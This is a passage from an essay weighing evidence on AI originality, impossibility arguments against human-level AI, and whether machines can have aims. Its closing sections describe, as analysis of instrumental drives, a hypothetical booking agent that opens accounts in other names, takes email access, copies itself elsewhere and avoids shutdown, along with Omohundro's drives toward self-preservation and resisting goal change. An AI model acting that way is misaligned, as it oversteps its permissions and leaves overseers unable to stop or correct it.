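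Alpöge gives an unusually specific account of who did what. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that can't be applied to whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the series had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them might make no sense.

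So a person provided the problem and an important part of the strategy. But Alpöge could not have supplied arguments that he did not understand when he published them. He works for Anthropic, so we should be cautious about his generous description of Claude's role, though admitting his ignorance does not obviously help his reputation as a mathematician. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should help anyone who wants to find out why it works.

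### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

The evidence is weaker in biology, where no program can check a discovery the way Lean checks a proof. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery that Claude had made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, and researchers first noticed it as an odd repeating sequence in DNA.

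Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of repeating DNA units next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases (ARTs).

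Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that noticing the pattern matters because ordinary database searches sort genes by features a researcher specifies beforehand, so they miss oddities nobody thought to specify. Session records show that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA directly, and the researchers traced the discovery to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Human scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats are highly active during infection, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

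A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their findings but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. It also said it knew of no earlier published description of the system.

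These claims can both be true, because Mestre may have found the enzymes first without Claude having learned about them from him. In that case Claude independently rediscovered something that its makers did not know but Mestre did. If Mestre's findings did reach the training data, Anthropic's claim of independence would be much weaker. The session records are evidence against simple recall, because they show Claude examining the sequences, but they can't show whether training had made it more likely to find this pattern remarkable.

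Outside experts were also cautious about the finding's importance. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who called the results interesting but preliminary and said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Sceptics have more reason to wait for further evidence in this case than in the other five.

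### Blind comparisons of research ideas

Famous successes are a poor guide to how original a typical output is, so we need controlled comparisons. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 experts to write proposals for research on language models and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in a similar style to hide their source from the 79 expert reviewers. The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel, at about 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas, but slightly less feasible.

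The comparison was not entirely fair to people, since most of the experts came up with their ideas on the spot. The model also repeated itself so much that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated on each topic were not near-duplicates of others. And an idea that wouldn't work can seem novel because nobody has bothered to try it.

The same researchers tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness fell significantly more for the machine's ideas than for the human ones. The machine's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

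This is good evidence that people can mistake unusual ideas for good ones, so we should be suspicious of claims that rest on first impressions. But the ideas came from a 2024 model, which is old by now, and the researchers did not let it test its ideas and discard the bad ones. The mathematical systems could do that, so their results don't depend on whether a reviewer found a proposal exciting.

### Who set the goals?

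Samuel's draughts program had already found something its maker did not know, but the mathematical cases settled questions that no mathematician had been able to answer. Independent people or programs have checked several of the proofs.

These cases don't settle whether machines can have strong autonomy, because people set the goals. OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes, Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis and Bloom chose the Erdős problems. AlphaEvolve can change its programs but not the scoring rule that its user wrote. Claude had the most freedom in the enzyme search, where it had to judge for itself which examples were interesting, but it was still pursuing somebody else's goal.

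These projects were not designed to test whether a system would reject its assigned problem or replace the standard of success, so their results are not evidence that it couldn't. A mathematician with goals of her own would leave a similar record of proofs if she worked only on problems chosen by her employer.

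## Has anyone proved that computers cannot match human intelligence?

A machine can settle a famous conjecture and still fall far short of people in general ability. Some philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists claim to have proved that computers will always fall short, or at least that nobody could build one that matched us in a realistic amount of time. If one of these proofs were correct, we could disregard recent progress, just as a physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the drawings. The proofs concern ability, unlike biological arguments that only living things can have aims.

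### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, let alone a person. The core argument is the same in the 2025 second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book as in the first. In simplified form, it is:

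1. AGI requires technology with intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

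"Complex" means more here than "complicated". A jet engine is complicated, but its parts keep the same jobs and engineers can calculate what it will do. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems:

- They gain and lose parts over time, and even kinds of parts.
- Their parts play different roles, which can change.
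- All four basic forces of physics are typically at work in them.
- You can't predict their path by averaging over the states they might be in.
- They have a steady supply of energy, so they don't generally settle into equilibrium.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
- They are chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can lead to large differences later.

The weather and the stock market are examples. Chaos alone makes long forecasts unreliable. A small measurement error that doubles every two days will be 1,024 times as large after twenty days.

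Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible": beyond today's technology, contrary to the laws of physics, and ruled out by mathematics. They mean the third. One of their examples is the halting problem, which is to write a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that no such program can exist. But Landgrebe and Smith support premise 4 in a different way. They survey the modelling methods that mathematicians have, argue that all of them fail, and say they are confident that future ones will fail too. A survey of known methods is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it can't rule out methods that nobody has thought of. (Rapaport's objection, that they show only what current mathematics can't do, seems right.)

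Some evidence suggests that the difficulty is severe. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that researchers have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and still can't model its behaviour. However, Simon takes the recent success of NASA missions such as DART, which deliberately hit an asteroid, as a sign that people can often find a good enough approximation when they really want one.

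Even if premise 4 is true, premise 3 is ambiguous. Simon points out that emulating a hurricane could mean predicting when and where one particular hurricane will reach land, or simulating a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Chaos prevents the first over long periods, but not the second. Someone who wants to upload her mind to a computer may need a copy that does exactly what she would have done, but building an AGI doesn't require copying anyone.

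The argument depends most on premise 2, which is also the least plausible premise. Matching an ability doesn't generally require a model of the thing that has it. A pocket calculator multiplies better than I do without modelling my neurons, and AlphaZero plays chess better than any grandmaster without modelling a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that games have fixed rules, whereas an AGI would have to cope with the world people live in, which is full of complex systems.

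Simon answers that people don't cope with complex systems very well either. Our best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If using such approximations counts as coping, a machine can cope by using them too. If it doesn't, people don't cope with hurricanes, and an AGI wouldn't have to in order to match human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on the claim that intelligence requires a system as complex as the brain, whether or not anyone can predict how that system behaves. But Simon sees no clear reason why a computer couldn't run such a system. He suggests that a neural network already has several of the seven features during training, since its weights keep changing and small differences can lead to different results.

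The comparison with perpetual motion also fails. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, and a well-tested law of physics rules it out. Human intelligence exists, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. So some arrangement of matter can be generally intelligent, and they need to show that no computer could do the same job in another way.

### Does Gödel's theorem put people ahead of machines?

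An older argument starts from a proven theorem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published the argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in books from 1989 and 1994.

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check whether any proof follows them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor disprove. (Gödel's original version assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption.)

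Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that facts about proofs became facts about numbers. For any such system F, he could construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, G would be false and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.

Lucas and Penrose use this to argue that the mind is not a computer:

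1. Suppose that some computer program can establish exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can.
2. The program's results are then those of a consistent formal system, F.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its statement G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. So the mathematician can establish a truth that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

The problem is with premise 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a system like F can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and F now stands for everything she could ever establish by her own reasoning. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove its own consistency, and there is no reason to think that she can prove it either.

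She may feel sure of it, but mathematicians have felt sure of systems that turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that looked obviously true, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) notes that Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who worried that arguments of this kind assume humans are infallible.

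Defenders reply that mathematicians' errors are slips, which they can correct when someone points them out. That is often true, but the beliefs left after all the corrections might still be inconsistent. A program can also make mistakes and correct them.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more modestly in 1967 that perhaps you can't be a machine whose program you know in full and also know to be sound. You might still be a machine and not know which one. Not knowing would hardly be surprising, since nobody has a complete list of the rules by which they reason.

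It also isn't obvious that a system is less intelligent because there is one true statement it can't prove. C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and nobody would infer from this that he is less intelligent than the rest of us.

In practice, the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from matching human mathematicians. Mathematicians can in principle derive nearly everything they publish from one standard set of axioms, so a program confined to those axioms could prove nearly all of it. AI systems already write proofs in Lean, a formal system that can't prove some statements of the kind Gödel described.

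### Would learning to be human-like take too long?

More recently, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) grants that cognition may be a form of computation and that a machine could have it in principle. But the paper claims that building such a machine from human data is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows explosively with the size of the problem.

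A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, n. If a method takes n² steps, an input of size 100 takes 10,000 steps, which a computer can finish almost instantly. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same input takes about 10³⁰ steps.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her data are pairs of a situation, s, and something a person might do in it, b. A situation is a string of up to n binary digits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, such that

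Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, for example, the fraction is 1%. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided that it doesn't shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. Ingenia doesn't need to succeed every time, but her probability of success must meet the same condition.

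This is a very low bar, and van Rooij and colleagues argue that she can't tractably clear it:

1. Anyone who could tractably build human-like AI from human data could tractably solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone who could tractably solve AI-by-Learning could tractably solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable.
4. Therefore, nobody can tractably build human-like AI from human data.

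In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive examples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin flip, and you have to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, and almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

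To connect the two problems, suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. You could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

- Give her method the examples, treating the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours.
- Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
- Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
- If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

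All these steps are fast, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method, neither does AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys", which seem human-like until someone tests them rigorously.

The best reply is *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which points out that AI-by-Learning means different things in the first two premises. Premise 1 needs a method that can learn from human behaviour, while Premise 2 needs one that can learn from the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. A method might work for human behaviour and fail for most other patterns. If so, Ingenia could succeed without showing that Perfect-vs-Chance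 can be solved.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. If you replace human behaviour in the proof with the labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, every step works as before. Yet neural networks have classified these photographs successfully since 2012. You could even "prove" in the same way that no computer can tractably learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

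Neural networks can learn to label photographs because photographs are highly structured. The designers of the successful networks chose a layout that suits images, which gave the networks an advantage over a blind search. Human behaviour is structured too. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules. Guerzhoy claims that the proof ignores this structure, but doesn't claim to know that the structure makes human behaviour learnable.

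Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that human behaviour contains arbitrary patterns after all, because a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. For example, someone could encrypt messages by hand, and no learner could predict the results without the key. But no other person could predict them either, so machines don't fall short of people here. Guerzhoy notes that the problem might become much easier if the data included the key and the written working.

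They also claim that Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than any real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. This conclusion doesn't follow, because they also made her task harder by requiring her method to work on data that need not resemble human behaviour.

How children learn is a further reason to doubt the proof. A child learns to behave like a human in a few years, from a limited number of examples, so the task must be feasible for a learner that starts with the right dispositions. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to supply those dispositions, and engineers might never find equivalent ones, but the proof doesn't address whether they can.

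Even a sound version of the theorem would be about human-like behaviour, which is different from ability. DeepMind trained a network to imitate human Go players, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. Similarly, a machine could become a better scientist than any person without behaving much like a human scientist.

Van Rooij and colleagues do have a good case against anyone who calls AGI inevitable. They point out that something can be possible in principle but still infeasible, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

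### Can any machine see what the data leave out?

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski make a narrower argument, about questions that more data of the same kind can't answer. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Many decisions depend on facts that are missing from the data.
2. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the missing facts, can fill the gap.
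3. Current AI research shows no sign of producing machines that are better than people at choosing credible assumptions.
4. So AI is not currently on a path to outperform people at this kind of reasoning.

Election polls are a good example of premises 1 and 2. If y is 1 for a supporter of some candidate and 0 for everyone else, the candidate's overall support is

E(y) = E(y | replied) × P(replied) + E(y | didn't reply) × P(didn't reply)

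where E is an average and P is a proportion of the people contacted. A poll reveals everything on the right-hand side except how many of the people who didn't reply support the candidate. In one example from May 2024, 54.4% of those who replied supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of people had replied. Without any assumption about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling ten times as many people would not have narrowed that range if the same proportion replied.

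Pollsters usually assume that people who don't reply are like similar people who do, which gives a precise answer that may be wrong. Dominitz and Manski prefer weaker assumptions, which give a range that is less precise but easier to believe. For instance, if you assume only that Trump's support differed by at most five percentage points between people who replied and people who didn't, his overall support was between about 49.5% and 59.3%.

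Medicine has the same problem. If you take one drug, nobody can observe what would have happened if you had taken another. A perfectly conducted randomised trial solves this for averages, but in real trials some people drop out or don't take what the researchers assigned them.

Premises 1 and 2 are true, but they apply equally to people, as Dominitz and Manski say themselves. Neither a brilliant pollster nor a brilliant machine can deduce the views of people who never answered the phone, just as neither can work out a card's rank from its suit. But superintelligence only requires a machine to deal with missing information better than people do, for example by choosing more sensible assumptions or working out which new data to collect.

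The argument therefore depends on premise 3. Dominitz and Manski support it by reviewing published research on machine learning, which usually assumes that missing data resemble the rest. They found none that used the weaker assumptions they recommend. This is a fair criticism of the research, but it is weak evidence about what AI systems can do. A language model trained on econometrics textbooks could suggest the weaker assumptions to a pollster, however its own developers handle missing data. To find out whether its suggestions are good, someone would have to compare them with those of human experts.

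### Two tests for an impossibility proof

One useful test is whether an argument would also rule out things that computers already do. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues fails it, as Guerzhoy's photographs show. (A well-known satire makes a similar point by "proving" that no machine could ever be larger than a person.)

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about language does badly on this test. According to Astral Codex Ten, they consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. They argue that nobody can collect a representative sample of conversations to train a machine on, because people keep behaving in new ways. If so, a system trained on old conversations should be very bad at new ones. ChatGPT came out the same week as their first edition, and language models now hold long conversations on subjects their developers never anticipated.

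Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to language models in the second edition. In a podcast summarised in *Show Notes for Episode 3*, Landgrebe says that these models learn surface patterns and produce persuasive language without grasping meaning in open contexts. If grasping meaning affects what a system can do, he should be able to describe conversations that people can manage and language models never will. Otherwise, a machine could match human performance without grasping meaning.

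The Gödelian argument passes this test, since no computer has done anything that Gödel's theorem forbids. The argument about missing data passes it too. The problem with both arguments is that the limits they rely on seem to apply to people as well.

Some of these arguments would rule out only machines that use today's methods. Dominitz and Manski limit their doubts to the current approach and accept that some new paradigm might do better. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that current neural networks can't become generally intelligent at any size, partly because they can't reorganise their own structure. But he also outlines what genuine machine intelligence would need, so he evidently thinks a different design could work. If he is right, investors should worry about companies building ever larger networks, but a better design could still lead to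 AGI.

Penrose's argument is meant to apply to every computer program, but not to every machine. He thinks the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. If so, engineers might one day build a device that uses them too.

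## Can a machine have aims of its own?

A machine could be excellent at every task people gave it and still want nothing. Samuel denied that any machine has a will, mostly because people write its instructions. Some biologists have since given a better reason, arguing that a thing can have aims of its own only if something is at stake for it. In their view, nothing is at stake for a computer program because it doesn't have to keep itself alive.

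### What a cell has to lose

A candle flame keeps itself going by melting wax and drawing it up the wick, but it makes neither the wax nor the wick. A living cell makes its own working parts. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three processes in a cell that depend on one another:

- Metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules.
- These molecules fold into working shapes and assemble into structures such as membranes, but only under the right conditions inside the cell.
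- The membranes, and the proteins embedded in them, maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves.

If one of these processes stops for long, the others stop too, and the cell dies. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis, and it takes constant work and energy.

Some things are therefore good for the cell and others bad, whether or not it feels anything. Sugar keeps the process going and a toxin stops it. A bacterium that swims toward sugar is pursuing an end that nobody gave it and that comes from its own organisation. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, add that self-repair alone isn't enough for agency. An organism must also regulate its own boundary and select among possible responses, partly based on its internal state. They stress that this selection requires neither consciousness nor a nervous system.

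By contrast, people build a program's processor and pay for its electricity. The program can sit on a disk for ten years and then run exactly as before. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues accept in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that engineers can give a system something that mimics motivation, but they hold that "true internal motivation can only arise from precariousness".

In simplified form, the argument is:

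1. A system has aims of its own only if some things are good or bad for the system itself.
2. Things are good or bad for a system only if it must act to keep itself in existence.
3. A computer program doesn't have to act to keep itself in existence.
4. Therefore, a computer program has no aims of its own, and any goal it pursues came from outside.

This argument is much stronger than the objection that people made the machine. The reply that people are products too doesn't answer it, because none of its premises depend on who made what. Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory, and Roli and colleagues accept that their conclusion might not apply to a robot built from living cells.

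The argument also holds up well for machine learning. Roli and colleagues argue that training always improves some score and that people choose the score, so developers still specify a system's goals even when they supply only data and a general training procedure. This is true even of a score that rewards exploration without a particular task. Jaeger makes the same point about language models, whose task of continuing text is very general but still comes from outside.

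### Would a simulated cell do?

An obvious reply is to write a program that maintains itself, but Jaeger denies that such a program would be alive, or that anything would matter to it. He grants that people have made something like it. Researchers have known for decades how to produce self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata, and some programs can rewrite their own rules as they run.

Jaeger's main reason is that engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its genes encode the enzymes that read them. How its proteins fold also depends on physical conditions that the genes don't specify. A simulated cell makes only simulated enzymes, and the processor running it would be the same whether the simulated cell lived or died. Putting the program into a robot doesn't change this, Jaeger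 argues, because people still supply the motors and sensors.

Whether Jaeger is right that no simulation could have real aims depends on what sort of thing an aim is. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, but a simulated chess player really plays chess, because a move is legal whatever produced it. Jaeger is right if having an aim is like being wet, but if it is like playing chess, a program that organised its behaviour around some end would really have that end. Jaeger shows that computers and cells are organised differently, but this doesn't establish which comparison is correct.

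He also cites Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist who argued that every simulation of an organism must leave out some of its possible behaviour. Even if Rosen was right, a machine could have an aim without being able to do everything an organism can, just as bacteria can have aims without being able to do everything crows can.

Some people argue that a machine could have aims of its own by imagining that someone replaces the neurons in your brain, one at a time, with electronic devices that do the same job. You never seem to stop being you, so the finished machine should have your mind and, presumably, your aims. Jaeger replies in the 2026 essay *The Cyborg Myth* that this assumes we could list everything a neuron does. Unlike a plank in a ship, which has one fixed job, a neuron grows, responds to hormones and neighbouring cells, and changes what it does according to its history. He is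 right that the thought experiment assumes what it needs to prove. But he also says that only the actual experiment would tell us whether the mind survives, so his objection leaves open whether a machine could have a mind.

### Novel uses for an engine block

Roli and colleagues' second argument is that lacking aims limits what a machine can do. An organism notices how its surroundings can serve its purposes. An engine block, for example, can be a paperweight, and you can also crack a coconut on one of its corners. Nobody could list all its uses in advance or deduce one from another. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't discover a really new use because it works only with the categories it started with. Since nothing matters to it, they argue, it also can't tell which features of an object are worth noticing.

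Roli and colleagues consider a robot that has to open coconuts. It might bump into an engine block by chance and detect that the block is hard and sharp. But if the solution takes several steps, and no single step brings visible progress, the robot has no basis for choosing which discoveries to keep. This is a real difficulty, but Sun and colleagues' model overcame a similar one with the help of partial credit. People often search blindly too. Roli and colleagues themselves quote the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch.

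They also say that an algorithm can find only what was at least implicit in its starting categories. This claim is very hard to test, because one can call any discovery implicit after the fact. It is also weaker than the argument about self-maintenance. That argument doesn't depend on it, because a machine could find many new uses for an engine block without caring about any of them.

(Another of their claims is simply too strong. They write that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in a LessWrong forum thread, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, points out that a language model's weights are exactly such a history. That is a fair correction, but having a history doesn't give a system anything to lose.)

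### Must an aim serve survival?

Premise 2 is the most questionable. A mathematician who skips meals to finish a proof has an aim that is certainly her own, though it does nothing for her metabolism. Jaeger explains most cases of organisms sacrificing themselves by the benefit to their relatives, and treats human suicide as an exception that takes considerable effort against an innate drive to survive. His account may explain where our motives came from, but it doesn't show that every aim must keep serving survival to be one's own.

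He could reply that only a creature that already cared about its life could come to care about theorems. That is true of every creature we know, but they all evolved, so we would see the same thing whether the connection was necessary or just the way it happened on Earth.

It is also unclear why self-manufacture matters, rather than just the risk of ceasing to exist. A program could rent its own computer and have to earn the rent by doing small jobs online. If its account reached zero, the hosting company would delete the only copy. This program would have to act to stay in existence, so premise 3 would be false of it. Jaeger could object that a programmer imposed the need to earn money, but then his argument would depend on who made the system after all, and the parity reply would apply. He could instead object that the program doesn't build its own parts, but then he would need to explain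 why building its own parts makes things matter to a system when the danger of being deleted does not.

The word "own" has two meanings here. The bacterium's aim of surviving is its own in the sense that nobody gave it that aim. But the bacterium didn't choose this aim and can't decide that something else is more important, so it lacks strong autonomy. Even if the biological argument succeeds, being alive is at most a requirement for strong autonomy and doesn't guarantee it.

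### Agency without a mind

Floridi agrees with Jaeger that AI has no mind. But Jaeger wants people to stop calling software an "agent", while Floridi thinks current AI is a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. In 2004 he and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed that something is an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. A system can meet these conditions without understanding anything. List (2025) writes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that Floridi and Sanders reserve free will for beings with special internal states, which only humans and "perhaps super-human beings" have.

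This seems a better way to talk about present systems than Jaeger's, because it lets us say that software did something without implying that it meant to. It also makes Floridi's scepticism less comforting than it sounds. If a system can act successfully without intelligence, its lack of intelligence doesn't mean that it will do only what people want.

### Aims as the best explanation

Other philosophers think we should look at how a system behaves and ask what best explains it. Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which you predict what a system will do by assuming it has certain beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. For Dennett, if this reliably yields a great many predictions, the system has beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

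Jaeger and colleagues reject this approach because it only treats organisms *as if* they were agents. Roli and colleagues warn that people are easily fooled. They give the example of a red dot on a museum wall that always seemed to dodge visitors' hands at the last moment, although a simple feedback mechanism controlled it.

List answers this by treating the success of explanations that appeal to aims as evidence that a system has them, just as the success of physics is evidence for gravity. He requires these explanations to be clearly better than the alternatives. We can say a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, but describing it as a switch explains its behaviour just as well. The same goes for the red dot and, List thinks, for a simple chess computer. For people, and perhaps for very complicated AI systems, we have no usable explanation that leaves aims out.

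He applies this to free will, which he says has three requirements. The system must act on goals and beliefs, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs must make the difference to what it does. The test for the last requirement is whether the system would have acted differently without the goal, and would still have acted the same way with the goal in slightly different circumstances. If I raise my hand because I want to vote yes, my action passes both parts of the test.

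List argues that a program running on a deterministic computer can have alternatives, and that denying this confuses two levels of description. The exact state of every circuit may fix what happens next, but the system's goals and beliefs are compatible with several actions, because many different circuit states could realise the same beliefs and might lead to different choices. Most philosophers already accept that free will is compatible with determinism, and List sees no reason to make an exception for machines.

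He is also not troubled that many AI systems act only when someone prompts them. He compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. A military drone that watched a coastline for months and dealt with threats nobody had defined in advance would show more initiative.

List doesn't claim that any current system has free will. He defines a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, wherever the desire came from. An agent that pursued its owner's goal by choosing sensibly among several plans could therefore meet all three requirements with only weak autonomy. List's account offers a good way to find out which goals guide a system, but not whether the system could replace them or whether anything matters to it.

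### Could a machine change its final goal?

Many people who worry about advanced AI also doubt that it would choose its own goals. If you care above all about looking after your children, you will refuse a pill that would make you stop caring, because you would then look after them less well. Similarly, a rational machine should protect whatever final goal it starts with.

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that this view relies on questionable assumptions about goals, and that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Suppose developers tell a machine to make the residents of a care home happy. At first it might count smiles. Later it learns that people smile out of politeness, that drugs can make them cheerful and confused, and that a widow may not want to stop grieving. By then its aim is quite different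 from the original one.

If the developers had a precise idea of happiness in mind, the machine seems only to have found out what its goal meant all along. But if they had no view about grief, there was nothing to find out, and the machine had to settle the question itself. Settling such a question is a modest way of setting a goal, and any system that takes instructions in ordinary language may have to do it.

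Yamada proposes a more direct route, an autonomous system in which one component evaluates possible actions and another can rebuild the first, including its goals. But it is hard to say what makes a new goal better than the old one. If the programmer supplies the standard, the programmer's goal still determines the others, and if there is no standard, the goals will only drift. People face the same problem and deal with it by judging some of their values against others. A machine with several goals that sometimes conflicted might do that too.

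Totschnig gives good reasons to think a machine could revise its final goal, but no evidence that any machine has. If one did, its makers might keep some influence over it. *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) suggests that programmers could pass on their values to a truly autonomous system only in the limited way that adults pass on theirs to children. Roli and colleagues go further and say that a machine that chose its own goals would "by definition" not share our interests. That doesn't follow, since children choose their own goals and often share many of their parents'.

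### Sub-goals that nobody asked for

A machine can do things its owner would hate without having aims of its own. Suppose you ask an AI agent to get a table for eight on Saturday at a fully booked restaurant. The restaurant releases a table whenever somebody cancels, so checking constantly would improve the agent's chances. The booking site allows each customer one place on the waiting list, so opening accounts in other names would improve them further. Access to your email would let the agent confirm a table faster. If you close your laptop, the agent will miss any later cancellation, so moving itself to another computer would also help.

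Suppose you ask an AI agent to get you a restaurant table. Its chance of success is 80% if it runs until Saturday and 30% if you switch it off tonight. An agent that picks the plan with the best chance of success will avoid being switched off, even though you never asked it to. Until you have your table, it will behave in one respect like a creature that wants to survive, though it doesn't fear death and will have no reason to keep running afterward.

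In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the general argument, which Bostrom later developed, that staying in operation, acquiring resources and stopping anyone from changing its goal will usually help a system achieve that goal, whatever it is. Not every system will do these things. A system must be able to foresee that they would help, and its developers may have trained it to respect limits or to stop when told. The gain from breaking a rule may also be tiny, as it would be if the restaurant had plenty of free tables.

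All of this is still weak autonomy. Jaeger is right that a program has no built-in drive to preserve itself, but a program that plans well enough may not need one.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

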